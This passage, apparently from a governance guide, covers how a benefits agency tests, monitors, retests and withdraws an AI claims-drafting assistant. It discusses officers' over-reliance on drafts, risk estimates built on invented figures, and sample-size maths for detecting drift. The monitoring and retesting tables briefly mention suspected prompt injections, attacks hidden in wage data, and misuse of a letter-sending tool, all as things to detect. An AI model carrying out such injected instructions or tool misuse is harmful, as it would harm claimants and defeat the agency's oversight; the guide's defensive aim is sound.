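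People also differ in how readily they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that West Point cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public. Military training may explain part of the gap, but cadets differ from the public in other ways. Background in AI made no clear difference, so a general course on AI may not make officers better reviewers.

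The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If officers can approve a draft with one click but must fill in a form to change it, the agency is encouraging them to approve it.

### Training and measuring the officers

Officers should practise on drafts from the actual assistant, some sound and some with planted errors, including omissions. They should learn straight away which drafts they judged correctly.

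*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to measure reliance. An officer records a decision before seeing the assistant's draft, and may change that decision afterwards. When the first decision and the draft disagree, the agency counts how often the officer switches to the assistant's answer, separately for correct and incorrect drafts. An officer who switches for 80 percent of the correct drafts and 20 percent of the incorrect ones is using the advice well, while one who switches for 80 percent of both is deferring to the assistant.

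This takes too long to do for every file, so the agency could do it during training and on a small sample afterwards. It should also track how many planted errors officers catch in ordinary work, how often they make a sound draft worse, and how long they spend on each file. Repeating these measurements every few months would show whether officers become less careful as they get used to the assistant.

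### The decision on the claims assistant

The official has the weakest evidence on handwritten files, where the serious error rate could be as high as 2 percent. Sending the year's 10,000 handwritten files to officers without a draft would avoid that risk but take about 500 extra officer-days.

That leaves 190,000 files. The test included 2,845 files of this kind and found no serious errors, which supports an upper limit of about 1.05 serious errors per 1,000 files. The official should therefore plan for up to 200 wrong recommendations a year, though the true number could be much lower.

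Suppose officers caught 70 of 100 planted errors in a trial. At 95 percent confidence, they might miss as many as 38 percent of such errors, so about 77 of the 200 wrong recommendations would become wrong decisions. This estimate combines two 95 percent limits, so the official can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

Officers can also introduce errors. Suppose they change 2 percent of drafts, or 3,800 a year, mostly to fix small mistakes in the summary. If one change in ten produces a wrong decision, that would add 380 wrong decisions a year, bringing the total to about 457.

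If officers working alone make a serious error on 5 files in 1,000, they would make 950 wrong decisions on the same files, so the assistant would roughly halve the number. But if more than about 23 percent of the officers' changes were wrong, the officers and the assistant together would do worse than officers alone. The official should have the officers' changes checked before relying on this comparison.

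People often overestimate how accurate the existing process is. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. The court's attorneys had about four minutes for each case. Refusing to deploy a tool is also risky if the existing process is this rushed.

The estimate excludes attacks because their number and effectiveness can't be predicted from a sample. The official should record that risk separately and list the $50,000 daily limit on payment increases as the main protection against large losses.

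Deployment with restrictions is reasonable on these invented figures. The assistant would draft recommendations only for typed English-language files, and the exclusions for dying claimants and new laws would still apply. If the agency had not run a trial with its officers, a pilot would be the better choice.

### What to monitor

Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were using two general chatbots for patient documentation. In January, the department's inspector general warned that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). The inspector general published the full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), in June.

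The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not classified the chatbots as high-impact and did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the output, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). By contrast, it had classified an AI tool designed for clinical notes as high-impact, which triggered testing and human oversight. VA's inspector general also found no AI-specific way to report safety events caused by AI-generated documentation. The inspector general identified a risk to patients, but without such reports the department would have struggled to find out whether anyone had been harmed. The head of VA's health service accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third.

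The number of systems to monitor was also growing quickly. VA reported 40 AI uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, according to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025).

NIST has no ready-made monitoring method for agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to describe six categories of monitoring and the problems in each. Practitioners lacked agreed baselines, thresholds and rules about who should act. The benefits agency can use the six categories to check that its plan has no large gaps. The thresholds below are invented:

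| Category | What the agency measures | What triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 50 random drafts a month, each read by two officers | Any serious error | The test lead examines more files of that kind |
| Operations | Pages received and pages processed | A mismatch on more than 1 percent of a day's files | The technician on duty holds the drafts |
| Human factors | Drafts that officers change; planted errors they catch | More than 110 changes a week or fewer than 50; a catch rate below 60 percent | The claims manager looks for the cause |
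| Security | Suspected injections; attempts to reach blocked systems | Any attempt to reach a blocked system | The security officer on duty stops the assistant |
| Compliance | Drafts for files outside the approved limits | Any such draft | The Chief AI Officer's staff investigate |
| Wider effects | Refusals and successful appeals by type of claimant | Twice the usual share of successful appeals in any group | The official who accepted the risk reviews the decision |

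For each file, the log should contain the model version, the pages the assistant opened, the draft, the officer's changes and reasons, the time spent and the final decision. The agency also has to decide who can read these logs and when to delete them. Surveys are a poor substitute for these logs. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic pop-ups unless they are unhappy.

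### How many files it takes to notice a change

Suppose officers normally change 2 percent of drafts, and the agency wants to know if that override rate has risen to 4 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of files needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

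The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for 5 percent and 80 percent. For 2 and 4 percent, the answer is about 390 files, and the agency should investigate if officers change 13 or more.

The assistant drafts about 760 files a day, so the agency could run this check twice daily, but it would then get about 24 false alarms a year. A weekly count is better. Out of 3,800 files, officers would change about 76 at the old rate and 152 at the new one. With a threshold of 110, the agency would almost certainly notice the rise within a week and would get a false alarm less than once a century. A single officer who handles 30 files a day would take 13 working days to reach 390.

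A rise may mean the assistant has got worse or officers have become too suspicious. A fall may be more worrying, because officers may have stopped checking. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 990 files. In either case, someone has to reread a sample to find the cause.

Serious errors are much harder to monitor directly. If their rate rose to 1 in 100, an agency checking 50 files a month would need six months to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. By then the assistant would have made about 950. Checking 300 files in a single month would give the same chance sooner but would take 50 officer-days. The agency could do this only in the first month and after a major change, and use the override rate and other quick signals the rest of the time.

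Appeals are a slow and biased signal of errors. They arrive months after the decision, and people who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. Many people who could contest a decision don't. In Los Angeles, for example, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt-collection cases.

### When to test again

M-25-21 requires agencies to set procedures for reassessing a system after a "significant modification", which Vought defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. An agency may not know whether a change has done that until it runs a test. It is easier to decide in advance which evidence each kind of change makes doubtful:

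| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Error rate, attack results and officers' catch rate | A full test on new files, fresh attacks and a trial with planted errors |
| Newly hired officers start using the assistant | Officers' catch rate | Training and a trial with those officers |
| The assistant gets a tool for sending letters | Attack results and limits on harm | Permission checks and attacks that try to misuse the tool |
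| The assistant starts reading employers' wage data | Error rate and attack results | A test on files that use the data, and attacks hidden in it |

To catch changes that the vendor reports late or not at all, the agency can run the same 300 old files through the assistant every month and compare the recommendations with earlier runs. If many more recommendations change than usual, the system has probably changed. If none change, the agency can claim only that fewer than about 1 in 100 recommendations would change, so the monthly check can't replace the full test after a model update. The check also can't detect changes in the claims people send.

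Small updates can add up. Ten updates might each change a few recommendations, and none would look serious when each version is compared only with the previous one. The agency should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested.

### Withdrawing the assistant safely

An official can stop the assistant only if the agency can still decide claims without it. If the agency has cut its staff to 27 officers, stopping the assistant would make the backlog grow by 476 claims a day. The agency needs trained staff it can call on from other work, and a rule that puts some claims first, such as those from people with no other income. It could practise by having each office work without the assistant one day a month. Officers would keep their skills, and the agency would regularly measure how well they do alone.

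If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the agency should take these steps:

1. The person on duty stops new drafts and holds any that officers have not yet acted on. Nobody needs a senior manager's approval to stop the assistant, but the official who accepted the risk must approve its return.
2. Technicians save the logs, settings and model version, and tell the vendor in writing not to delete its copies.
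3. Managers tell officers what went wrong and which drafts to distrust. The agency also informs the Chief AI Officer and tells claimants to expect delays.
4. Staff identify every decision the fault could have affected and begin correcting the wrong ones.
5. The agency writes to affected claimants in plain language, reopens any appeal deadlines it lawfully can, and explains how to ask for a human review.

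The fourth step is likely to take the most work. A faulty update that ran for ten working days could have affected 7,600 files. If 30 percent were refusals, officers should reread those 2,280 first, because the claimants may have no income. At 12 files a day, that would take 190 officer-days. Officers would then check the approvals, and lawyers would need to decide whether the agency must recover money from people who did nothing wrong.

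The agency shouldn't wait for claimants to complain, since many won't know that a faulty draft influenced their case. When someone does appeal, the reviewer should read the original file before seeing the assistant's draft or the first officer's reasons. Otherwise the same omission could mislead a second person.

Before putting the assistant back into use, the agency should treat the repaired version as a new system and test it on files other than those used to diagnose the fault. Officers who have seen the assistant fail may reject good drafts for a while, so the agency also needs to measure again how much they rely on it.
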